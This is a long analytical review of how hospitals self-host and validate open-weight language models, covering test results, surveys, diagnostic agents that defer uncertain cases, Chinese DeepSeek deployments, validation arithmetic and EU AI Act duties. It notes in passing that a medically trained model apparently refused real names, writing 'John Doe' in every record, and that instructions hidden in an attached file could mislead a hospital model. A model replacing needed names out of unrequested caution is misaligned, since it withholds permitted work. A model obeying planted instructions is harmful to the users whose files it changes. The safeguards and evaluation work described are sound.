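The team's test of document access is more informative because it covers the local installation as well as the model. Developers wrote 180 questions about fee rules, clinical guidelines and hospital manuals, using Anthropic's Claude for the first drafts. They put each question to the system three times under three conditions. In the first, the model had no documents; in the second, it received ten passages found by a single keyword search; and in the third, it could search and read the files itself and run small programs on them.

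| Type of question | Number | No documents | One keyword search | Model searches for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 73 | 1.4% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Combining several sources | 39 | 0.9% | 91.5% | 98.3% |
| Filtering or counting | 30 | 0% | 16.7% | 87.8% |
| Information not in the files | 18 | 100% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Reading a figure or table | 11 | 0% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Identifying an edition | 9 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
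| All questions | 180 | 10.7% | 81.3% | 97.2% |

Without documents, the model got credit almost only for answering that the information was unavailable. The difference between giving it ten passages and letting it search for itself comes mainly from questions such as which items on a list meet a condition, because ten passages rarely contain the whole list. Even when the model could search, 15 of its 540 answers were wrong, and 11 of those were to questions of this kind. A hospital could therefore tell staff to check counts and lists with particular care.

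The weights were the same throughout, so the increase from 81.3% to 97.2% came entirely from the surrounding software. No one could have predicted it from a benchmark score for Kimi K2.6. The result supports the argument for testing in-house, where testers have the actual documents and tools.

The study also has weaknesses, several of which Enda and colleagues acknowledge. The people who built the document collection also wrote the questions, and the overall figure depends on the mix of question types they chose. The team compared its system with a basic keyword search that it had not tuned. It also checked the reference answers against the converted files, one of which contained a conversion error, so the system could earn a mark for repeating that error. The team later corrected the file.

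#### Safeguards and status

The hospital decides centrally which tools each group of staff can use. Neither the staff nor the model can alter the hospital documents, and the programs that the model writes run in an isolated environment. Instructions hidden in an attached file could still mislead the model, but it could then change only that user's own conversation and files and any shared folders the user can edit. The platform records which tools the model used, and answers name the file they came from so that staff can check the original. Standing instructions tell the model not to replace an unclear number on a scanned form with a plausible one.

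Enda and colleagues treat running the platform as part of the hospital's ordinary IT operations and do not describe an approval process like Bonn's. Their evaluation was exempt from ethics review because it used no data about patients or staff.

The platform has been in use on the hospital network since 14 September 2026. Its effects on users and their work are still unknown. The team plans first to compare how long staff take to register cases before and after connecting the model to the electronic health record. It then plans to study staff behaviour and, later, the quality of care and patient outcomes.

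### The survey in Magdeburg

University Medicine Magdeburg, another German university hospital, launched a self-hosted chat service in March 2025 and surveyed its users two months later. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports 91 complete responses from 322 registered users. About 60% were moderately or extremely satisfied with the quality of the answers, and 44% said they saved at least half an hour a week. Twelve users complained of false answers, such as invented references.

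The time savings are the users' own estimates, and Grünig and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Only 27 respondents worked in health care, and some of them used the service for decision support, which is much riskier than drafting letters. Staff can easily move from one to the other in a general chat service without anyone validating the new use.

Grünig and colleagues also calculate that the service cost about €150 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), roughly ten times the price of a public cloud service. This figure leaves out maintenance and upgrades. They think hospitals may accept the extra cost in exchange for control over sensitive data.

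### A diagnostic agent that hands over uncertain cases

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a hospital could use its control over a model to decide which individual outputs to trust. They built a diagnostic agent that runs entirely on local machines and gave it simulated consultations based on real patient records. The agent questions a second model, which answers as the patient, then requests examinations and test results and gives a diagnosis.

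Qwen-3.5, the best of four open-weight models tested, was right on 90.0% of 551 cases covering seven conditions. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model that runs in the cloud, was right on 90.7% with the same software around it, so using a local model reduced accuracy only slightly in this test. On a harder set of published case reports from many specialties, Qwen-3.5 was right on 72%.

A doctor cannot tell from an average of 90% which diagnoses are wrong, so the team ran each case five times and measured how closely the five diagnoses agreed. When a correct and an incorrect diagnosis were compared at random, the correct one had the higher agreement score about 86% of the time. Using the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words instead lowered this to about 75%.

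Zhang and colleagues then simulated a rule under which the agent handles a case alone only if the agreement score is at least 0.90. They used GLM-4.5-Air for this part. Of the 551 cases, 272 met the threshold, and 269 of those diagnoses (98.9%) were correct. The other 279 cases, which contained 49 errors, would have gone to a doctor. With only 272 cases above the threshold, the true error rate for cases the agent handles alone could still be around 3%.

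Agreement is useful because it falls when information is missing. When the researchers withheld the patient's initial history, accuracy dropped from 90.6% to 70.2% and agreement also fell. The model's own probabilities barely changed, and for pneumonia they rose even though accuracy fell. But agreement cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time. In one case the agent consistently diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

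The method does not require open weights, since a hospital could ask a vendor's model the same question five times. But the hospital would have to pay for each run, and the vendor could change the model after the hospital had set its threshold. When the researchers replaced one small part of the installation, the component that compares the diagnoses, the share of cases above a threshold of 0.85 rose from 63% to 74%, but accuracy did not improve. They conclude that each installation needs its own calibration.

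#### A cheaper check that uses the weights

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, found a way to avoid most of the repeated runs. They used a much smaller model with four billion parameters. After each consultation, their software shows the model the collected evidence without the proposed diagnosis and asks whether it is sufficient, on a five-step scale. Instead of having the model write an answer, the software reads the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that it assigns to each step, after correcting for the model's general preference for some options. The score is

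*S* = 0·*p*₁ + 0.25·*p*₂ + 0.5·*p*₃ + 0.75·*p*₄ + 1·*p*₅.

If the model puts 60% on the highest step, 30% on the next and 10% on the middle one, the score is 0.875. On the same 551 cases, 98.9% of the diagnoses in the top-scoring half were correct. This was as good as the result with five runs and took about 80% less computation. The method makes practical use of the model's internal values, which a vendor might not provide.

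Qiu and colleagues also propose a test that a hospital should pass before it lets the agent handle any cases alone. The hospital uses a sample of local cases to calculate a cautious lower limit for the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct, and the limit must reach 95%. If all *n* accepted cases in the sample are correct, the limit is *n*/(*n* + 2.71), so 52 cases are enough. Many hospitals could collect 52 cases, but someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each. The 95% target is also lenient, since it would allow one in twenty of the diagnoses that no doctor reviews to be wrong.

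The results varied widely between groups of patients. For acute abdominal pain, a single run came so close to the target that the procedure switched to five runs. For a mixture of specialties, where the small model got only 48% of cases right, the procedure sent every patient to a doctor. It did the same for liver cancer records from the researchers' own hospital when they removed the imaging reports. The same weights can therefore be good enough for one department and unusable in another, and a hospital can use the local test to find this out before any patient is at risk.

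### The missing error rate

The three hospital teams measured isolation, stability, user satisfaction and accuracy on prepared questions, but none reports how often the system makes a critical error in routine patient care. To find out, experts would have to check a random sample of everyday outputs, as in the check of the bank's credit memos.

Bonn came closest, because its radiologists used the system on real work. But they reported errors in a survey a few days later, so any they overlooked while editing a draft, such as an omission, would go unreported. Nowak and colleagues list the lack of blinded review by independent experts among the study's limits, along with its single hospital, small number of users and short duration. They also describe the results as a snapshot of "a past model". They expect newer models to be more accurate, but a hospital that installs one would have to check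 that.

Hokkaido's reasons are partly procedural. Measuring the effect on work uses data from patient records, and observing users counts as research on hospital staff, so both need ethics review. The team therefore demonstrated its clinical tasks on synthetic data, although the hospital had chosen a local system so that it could process real data safely. An automated test covered 13 work scenarios but checked only whether the model used the expected tools, not its answers.

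The diagnostic studies contain proper error rates, but these come from past cases and mostly from simulated consultations. Zhang and colleagues say that their benchmarks do not replace tests on independent data or in a working clinic. They also found lower accuracy for older patients and could not tell whether this was because of the model or because those patients' cases were more complicated. Qiu and colleagues warn that a test on past cases cannot replace monitoring after launch. They did not measure how much time doctors would need for reviews.

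Privacy rules, a main reason for self-hosting, can also prevent a hospital from comparing its model with closed ones. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* describes a test in which the hospital's rules barred the researchers from sending records to closed models. They could compare several open-weight models, but could not tell whether a closed model would have made fewer mistakes. Without that comparison, a hospital can still establish whether its system is good enough, but not whether it is the best available.

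Version control also helps validation less in practice than the argument suggests. Hokkaido has kept updating its platform since September, and it used one version of the serving software for its demonstrations and a later one for its speed tests. Nowak and colleagues recommend newer models as a remedy for slow responses. Hospitals have good reasons for such changes, and a model that never changes will eventually fall behind new medical guidelines. Self-hosting lets the hospital choose when to revalidate, but every substantial change still requires revalidation. The Hokkaido team could rerun its 180 questions after each update to see which answers had become worse.

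### When the builders are also the testers

Bank supervisors ask for reviewers who are independent enough to be objective, and a hospital that builds its own system can easily end up without any. In Hokkaido, the developers wrote the test questions, and the paper discloses that its first author founded and owns shares in the company that helped develop the platform's web application. In Magdeburg, the centre that built the service also ran the survey, and it offered free data storage to the three units that returned the most questionnaires. Bonn's research IT department helped build and evaluate the system.

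All three teams published unflattering results, and there is no sign that any of them hid poor ones. But developers tend to test for problems they have already thought of. An outsider might have asked Hokkaido's assistant the vague or misspelled questions that a tired nurse would type.

A hospital can get a more independent check without giving up control of its data. Zhang and colleagues had physicians review 181 of the agent's diagnoses under blinded conditions. In 4.4% of the cases, they accepted the agent's diagnosis and rejected the one in the patient's record. The automatic scoring had treated the record as correct, so developers who relied on it alone would have counted those diagnoses as the agent's mistakes. A hospital could ask doctors from another department to review a sample of real drafts in the same way, if it can spare the doctors from patient care.

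## The view that the burden falls on institutions that cannot carry it

Critics of self-hosting agree that a hospital should test the model it runs, but they doubt that most hospitals have the people to do it. Their main example is China, where at least 300 hospitals had started using DeepSeek's models by early March 2025, less than two months after the company released its R1 model. A 2025 commentary in the medical journal JAMA warned that hospitals were moving "too fast, too soon". It was co-written by Wong Tien Yin, an eye specialist and the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools.

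Wong and his co-authors warn that DeepSeek tends to produce plausible but false statements, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*. Some doctors will trust these statements and make wrong diagnoses. More cautious doctors will check the output, which takes time they may not have when a patient needs treatment quickly. Local installation reduces some privacy risks but "shifts security responsibilities to individual healthcare facilities", many of which lack adequate defences against hackers. The commentary also warns that in places with few doctors, patients can now get health advice from AI but often have no clinician to check it.

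Other hospitals can reuse Bonn's automated isolation tests, but they still need someone who can run them and fix whatever fails. Hospitals have even less guidance for checking a model's medical performance. Wong told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor a model in a healthcare setting.

### How DeepSeek spread through Chinese hospitals

The Chinese government had encouraged hospitals to use AI before DeepSeek released R1. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that three national health agencies published a guide in 2024 that listed 84 uses for AI in health care. R1 then gave hospitals a strong model with free weights. Early reactions were often enthusiastic. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (Chen and Miao, 2025) described a 40-fold increase in the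 efficiency of patient follow-up.

Lv and colleagues collected announcements made in the first two months after R1's release by China's 20 top-ranked hospitals and ten early adopters elsewhere. Almost all of those that described their installation ran it locally, partly because of policy requirements and partly because patient data is hard to anonymise. Six of the leading hospitals named a specific size of model, and five of them ran the full version with 671 billion parameters. Only two of the ten other hospitals did. The other eight used distilled versions with 70 or 32 billion parameters, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the large one.

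A good test result for the full model is weak evidence of how well a distilled version works. Lv and colleagues estimate that the full model costs at least 2 million yuan a year to run, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 yuan for the 32-billion-parameter version. These figures cover hardware but not the doctors' time that testing would take. A hospital that can afford only the smaller model has more reason to test, because that model is weaker, but probably has less money for testing.

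Many Chinese doctors seem to use DeepSeek little, which would limit the harm it can do where it is installed. *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions. About 43% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80% had never used it to help with clinical documentation. Deployment was about twice as common in eastern China (48%) as in the west (23%). Liu and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and online platforms, so the figures may not represent Chinese hospitals as a whole. The figures also don't show how many doctors ask DeepSeek about diagnoses.

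### What 48 leading hospitals disclosed

The best evidence on whether hospitals tested DeepSeek before installing it comes from *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals, most recently on 28 June 2025, and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 hospitals. The first dated from 10 February, three weeks after R1 became available, and a month later there were 37.

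These hospitals intended 35 of the 58 deployments to assist with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatments or medication. They didn't name a medical specialty for 41 deployments or the DeepSeek version for 32, and they disclosed even less about testing.

| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments (of 58) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That it had assessed the model before deployment | 21 | 36% |
| Results of the assessment | 13 | 22% |
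| Risks and countermeasures | 5 | 9% |
| The test cases, the method or how it calculated the results | 0 | 0% |

Of the 13 results, 12 were accuracy figures and one was a response time. No hospital reported whether the answers were complete or equally good for different groups of patients. One children's hospital said it monitored the model with its own evaluation framework but gave no details.

The accuracy figures were 90% to 100% for diagnosis and 85% to 95% for treatment recommendations. Jiang and colleagues compared them with 27 published studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 89% in the studies that checked diagnoses against a known answer, and experts' ratings of treatment recommendations corresponded to 64% to 87%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hospitals tend to overstate the model's performance.

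That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The hospitals and the researchers tested different tasks on different patients, and a hospital that has tuned its installation to its own records might really get better results. Outsiders cannot check this because the hospitals published no methods. Jiang and colleagues also suggest a motive for exaggeration, since hospitals advertised their installations on social media and others did not want to seem backward.

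The published studies can't replace the missing hospital tests. None of the 27 evaluated a model as a hospital had deployed it. Twenty-two used simulated cases and five used real ones, and the median test set had 21 cases. Twenty appeared after May 2025, too late to inform the decision. Thirteen of the studies warned of inappropriate recommendations, a risk mentioned in only one of the 58 hospital disclosures.

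Jiang and colleagues counted only what hospitals said in public, so they could not distinguish a hospital that tested its model thoroughly but kept quiet from one that tested nothing. Because so little time passed between the model's release and its installation, they think most hospitals skipped a full assessment. They covered only leading hospitals and expect that smaller ones do worse, which is likely, but they did not check. They also did not measure effects on patients. Their review therefore shows that outsiders had almost no evidence that these systems were safe, but not how often the hospitals themselves had any.

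### The arithmetic of a clean test

A test on 21 cases can prove very little, even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a model makes a critical error in a share *p* of all cases. The chance that *n* independent cases contain no error is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

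For large samples this is almost the same as the 3/*n* used for the bank's credit memos. The table also shows the time reviewers need at ten minutes per case.

| Cases, all without a critical error | Error rates the test rules out | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% | Under 2 hours |
| 21 | Above 13% | 3.5 hours |
| 59 | Above 5% | 10 hours |
| 299 | Above 1% | 50 hours |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | 500 hours |

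A hospital that wants to rule out error rates above 1% therefore needs about 50 hours of review for one task in one configuration of the model. If it uses the model for ten tasks, from discharge summaries to appointment letters, it needs about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work for one doctor.

A small hospital needs as many test cases as a large one. A university hospital that produces 30,000 discharge summaries a year spends 50 hours on the test, or six seconds per summary. A small hospital that produces 600 spends the same 50 hours, or five minutes per summary, which could cancel much of the time the model saves. The same is true of a community bank's loan memos or a small court's case summaries.

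These figures rest on favourable assumptions. The test cases must be a random sample of the hospital's future cases, the errors must be independent, and the reviewer must notice every critical error. The first two assumptions fail if reviewers pick tidy records or if all the cases come from one ward. If reviewers miss one in five critical errors, the hospital needs 373 clean cases instead of 299. If it has two doctors read each case, the hours double.

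The least realistic assumption is that the test finds no errors. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. If one error appears, the hospital needs 473 cases in total to rule out error rates above 1%, which takes 79 hours. With two errors, it needs 628 cases and about 105 hours. The hospital should set these numbers before testing, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, it will sometimes approve a bad model.

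After a change, the hospital can reuse the old records and any reference answers, but someone has to read the new output. A new prompt for discharge summaries affects one task and takes another 50 hours to review. New weights or a different quantisation affect all ten tasks, so two such changes a year would mean about 1,000 hours of review. Tasks with a single correct answer, such as extracting a date of birth, take much less time to retest because software can compare the new answers with the reference answers.

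Supporters of self-hosting can reasonably object that a 1% limit is too strict for a draft that a doctor corrects. Ruling out error rates above 5% takes 59 cases without an error and ten hours, which even a small hospital could probably manage for one or two tasks. But with the lower standard, the hospital relies more on doctors to notice the remaining errors, and the JAMA commentary warns that busy doctors may miss them. The arithmetic therefore supports the critics most strongly where a hospital wants to use one model for many purposes, or where nobody reads the output carefully.

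### Which hospitals test on their own data

The most detailed figures on hospitals' testing come from the United States and mostly concern predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Such predictions are easier to check than generated text. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of the hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated most or all of their models on their own data in 2024.

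| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Checks after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small, remote "critical access" hospitals | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Size makes less difference than the critics' argument suggests. The share of hospitals that test most of their models for accuracy is nine percentage points lower among small hospitals than large ones, but 35 points lower among independent hospitals than those in a group. The second gap was 22 points in 2023, when 44% of independent hospitals and 66% of group members did this testing. A likely explanation is that a small hospital in a group can rely on specialists at headquarters, while an independent hospital has to find its own.

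The hospitals reported this information themselves, and it does not show how good the tests were. About half of the hospitals surveyed did not respond, and those with little to report may have been less willing to respond.

Weak testing has not kept hospitals from adopting generative AI. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey and found that a third of the hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks for most of their models. Of these hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI in their patient record systems, compared with 61% of hospitals that did only one check and 40% of hospitals that did all three. Hospitals that did all three were more likely than the others to be planning to start within a year, perhaps because they took longer to prepare.

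Two smaller surveys had similar findings, though both come from organisations with something to sell. The market-research firm Black Book asked hospitals whether they could give a regulator or insurer a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days. According to HIT Consultant (2025), 22% were highly confident that they could, but only 15% of the smallest hospitals were. UPMC, a hospital group that promotes its own testing platform, reports in *Validation and Trust* (2026) on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders. Nearly all said that they evaluated outside AI products before using them, but fewer than half had a dedicated environment for doing so, and methods ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots.

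It matters whether hospitals cannot test AI or choose not to, because a hospital that lacks skills needs help, while one that thinks testing is optional may only need a rule. The leaders in UPMC's survey named limited resources, lack of time and a shortage of specialists as barriers to adopting AI. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models*, studied hospitals' testing in 2023. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, they suggest that cost and missing technical skills hold some hospitals back, while others underestimate the possible harm, have no financial reason to test or believe that nobody requires it.

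American hospitals have so far mostly avoided taking on the burden that worries the critics. Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Among these, 85% had tools from outside developers and 61% had tools from the supplier of their patient record system. Only 29% had developed any themselves, and the researchers think that most self-developed AI consists of adjustments to commercial models. Hospitals in a group, large hospitals and those with high profit margins were more likely to develop their own. The American hospitals that take on this work therefore tend to be those best able to do it, but the Chinese announcements show that free weights can also attract hospitals with fewer resources.

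### Six small models in Lausanne

Hospitals with little money can usually run only small models, so critics also ask whether these are good enough. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six models of 8 to 24 billion parameters at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, running them on three older graphics processors. The team used stored records in French and did not use the models in patient care.

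Three of the seven tasks required the models to find information. The team scored these with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the items and most of what it finds is correct.

| Task | Test material | Best result of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an invented fact planted in a letter | 500 discharge letters, half with the fact | F1 of 0.998 |
| Marking names, dates and other personal details | 3,687 records | F1 of 0.34 |
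| Finding immune-related side effects of treatment | 400 cancer patients' discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
| Translating letters into English | 20 letters | No invented content |
| Summarising letters for doctors | 40 letters | Word-overlap score of 0.17 out of 1 |
| Rewriting letters for patients | 14 letters | No gain in readability |
| Suggesting diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | No model rated satisfactory on any criterion |

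The planted fact was that a dinosaur called Jackson is purple, which is easy to spot in a medical letter. Models that found it almost every time did badly at recognising side effects that doctors describe in many ways. A hospital that had run only the first test would have greatly overestimated the models.

Medical training did not help either. Meditron3-Phi4, a version of the general model Phi4 further trained on medical material, invented content in 11 of 20 translations, compared with 2 of 20 for Phi4. Another Meditron model gave the patient's name as "John Doe" in every record, which a hospital could not have guessed from the model's description. Xu and colleagues suspect that its safety training taught it to avoid real names, which would make it useless for finding and removing them.

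An older and much smaller kind of language model scored 0.94 at marking personal details after the hospital trained it on 3,010 of its own annotated documents. The comparison with the six new models is uneven because they got no examples. It still suggests that a hospital with one narrow task may do better with a specialised tool, if it can pay people to annotate the documents.

The results probably understate what a small hospital could achieve now. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and Xu and colleagues gave them no examples and no tools for searching documents. Hokkaido's experience shows how much the surrounding software can add. The summary score is also a poor measure because it counts words shared with a reference text, which penalises correct summaries that are worded differently. But a hospital cannot assume that a newer small model has solved these problems, because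 Qiu and colleagues found uneven results across specialties.

Xu and colleagues write that having clinicians grade the summaries would have been the most direct test, but it was "infeasible" because it takes so long and few experts were available. They used the word-overlap score instead. If a university hospital with a research team cannot find reviewers for 40 letters and six models, a district hospital will struggle to find them for 299 cases per task.

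Xu and colleagues defend their small samples by arguing that failures in as few as ten cases are enough to show that a system is unreliable. This holds for models that fail often. If a model makes a critical error in 20% of cases, a test of ten cases has about an 89% chance of revealing at least one. If the error rate is 1%, that chance falls to about 10%. A hospital with few reviewers can therefore reject an unsuitable model after a small test, but it would need a much larger test to show that a good model is safe.

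They propose that other hospitals follow the same procedure: define the task and the errors that matter, collect representative local records, measure several aspects of performance, and study the failures before making changes. A small hospital could first test each model on ten cases, drop any that fail, and run the long test only on the one or two that remain.

### What the critics would change

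Jiang and colleagues want regulators to hold both hospitals and the firms that build hospital tools on downloaded models accountable for testing. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI set requirements mainly for the companies that provide the technology. Jiang and colleagues would extend them to cover validation, continuous monitoring and reporting of results in hospitals. They would also require public disclosure of test data, methods, performance and risks, and have an independent third party verify the disclosures.

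Mandatory disclosure would fix the problem they document most clearly in their review, since outsiders could then see whether a 95% accuracy figure came from 20 cases or 2,000. It would also push hospitals that regard testing as optional to do it. But a hospital with no reviewers would still have to pay for outside help, share the work with others or stop using the model. Critics who think such hospitals should never have installed the model may welcome its removal, but patients would lose any benefit it brought, and that loss could be largest in places with few doctors.

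The second remedy is to keep an accountable vendor. A company that sells the same discharge-summary tool to 100 hospitals can spend 500 hours testing it, which works out to five hours per hospital. It can also employ specialists whom no single small hospital could afford, and a contract can require it to repeat the tests after each update.

Defenders of self-hosting reply that hospitals have to test vendors' products too. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises joint guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Under it, hospitals should ask vendors for model cards and data on bias, and also test on local data. Yet among independent American hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, only 41% had tested most of their models for accuracy. Of the same hospitals, 82% used models from the supplier of their record system and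 only 23% had built any themselves. In the 2023 data, hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test locally, according to Healthcare Dive. This is probably because a hospital that can build a model also has people who can test one.

The reply is right that a hospital must also test products it buys, but this does not fully answer the critics. A hospital that skips its local test of a vendor's finished product still has some evidence from the vendor's own tests for that use, while one that skips testing a self-hosted model may have none. Vendors' tests differ in quality, and a hospital that never asks to see them cannot know how much protection they offer. Shared testing bodies could provide similar evidence for open-weight models. Who pays when a patient is harmed is a separate legal question.

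The third remedy is to restrict what a hospital may do with a model it has barely tested. The Lausanne results are evidence for using small models to look up facts in a record, where a doctor can quickly check the source, and against using them to suggest diagnoses. Bonn set a similar limit on a much larger model, approving it for text support but not for autonomous clinical decisions. Most of the Chinese deployments that Jiang and colleagues found would have exceeded such a limit, because the hospitals intended them to help with diagnosis.

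A written restriction is hard to enforce in a general chat service like Magdeburg's. A hospital can enforce one by offering only the functions it has tested, each with a fixed prompt and a fixed type of document. Offering two functions instead of ten cuts review from about 500 hours to about 100, but staff lose the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

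## The view that developers and shared testers should supply the evidence

A small hospital could also save review time by relying on tests that others have already run. Institutions are mostly downloading the same few models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that most new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, are based on Chinese models, chiefly Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. If each of the 300 Chinese hospitals that adopted DeepSeek early had tested it on discharge summaries for 50 hours, the total would have been 15,000 hours. One team could have checked ten times as many cases as each hospital did in 500 hours and published the results.

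Under this arrangement, developers would publish what only they know, such as the training data and the faults they saw during development. Testing bodies would measure each model on common tasks, and each institution would check only what is specific to its own records and software. Small institutions would gain most, because they pay the most per document when they test alone. So far, developers publish much less than this, and public testers mostly test for other things.

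### What EU law requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act makes developers document general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The version in force since July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces, gives them four duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and with what results, and give it to the authorities on request;
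- to give those who build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties would help a hospital's or bank's testers most, but open-source releases are exempt from both. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The law exempts these releases because it considers them highly transparent. That is a poor argument from a tester's point of view, because testers cannot learn from the weights what the developer trained the model on or which tests it failed.

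#### The limits of the exemption

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) denies the exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use, require a separate licence for particular uses, or restrict use above a certain number of users. A licence may still require credit to the developer. The published information on use must also cover the model's limitations, so a developer that leaves them out may lose the exemption.

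DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which meets the licence condition. Kimi K2.6 probably meets it too. Its licence requires only that very large commercial products give attribution, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. Kimi K3 probably does not meet the condition, because large businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement. If it does not, Moonshot AI would owe fuller documentation to anyone who builds a system on K3 in the EU.

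The exemption also ends where a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its developer gives 14.8 trillion tokens for the main phase of training. The result is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a third of the threshold, without the later training in reasoning. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters at a time and would cross the line at about 52 trillion tokens, but its model card gives no token count. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the card whether the exemption applies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable.

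Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in them and report serious incidents. These duties concern large-scale dangers, so a developer can fulfil them all without ever testing its model on hospital discharge summaries.

A hospital that tunes a model on its own records does not normally become the model's developer in law. Under the Commission's guideline, it does so when the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For R1, that would be about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far beyond any hospital's means. However, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, an institution that builds the model into a system there can count as the model's provider and take on a provider's duties.

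#### The documentation form

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form that specifies who receives each piece of information. Those who build on a model learn its architecture, its intended uses, the hardware it needs and the broad type of training data, such as web pages or user data. Only the authorities learn whether the data covered fields such as health care or law, and how the developer checked it for bias. Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic also goes only to the authorities, though a bank could use it to establish where its copy came from.

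The form has no field for test results or known failures. Developers who sign the code promise to answer further questions about a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, if a builder needs the answers to understand the model. A hospital could use this promise to ask whether anyone had tested the model on German medical text. But the promise does not cover exempt open-source models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the code by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

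#### Enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

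The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a reporting channel for organisations that build on a model. This gives a small hospital some leverage over a developer that ignores its questions, if the developer is obliged to answer them.

The office may be slow to follow up such reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of 36 will probably deal with the most dangerous models before it turns to gaps in a model card.

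### Two model cards compared

The hospital in Hokkaido runs Kimi K2.6, and the one in Bonn ran DeepSeek-R1 in its pilot. Both developers publish a model card with the weights. The table compares Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* card and DeepSeek's card with what a tester at a hospital or bank would want to know.

| What a tester needs | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | The stages of training, but not the sources |
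| Intended use | Coding and agent features, with no uses to avoid | No stated uses or exclusions |
| Known failures | None, except that video input is experimental | Repetition or incoherent text at the wrong settings; sometimes skips its reasoning, which can make answers worse |
| Tests on hospital or bank work | No separate clinical test; 27.9% on professional tasks, some from investment banking | No separate clinical or banking test |
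| Settings for running it | Yes | Yes, including advice to put all instructions in the user's prompt |

The cards are written for engineers, who would find them useful. DeepSeek recommends a temperature (a setting for how random the model's choice of words is) between 0.5 and 0.7, and a hospital that ignored this could blame the model for poor output caused by the setting.

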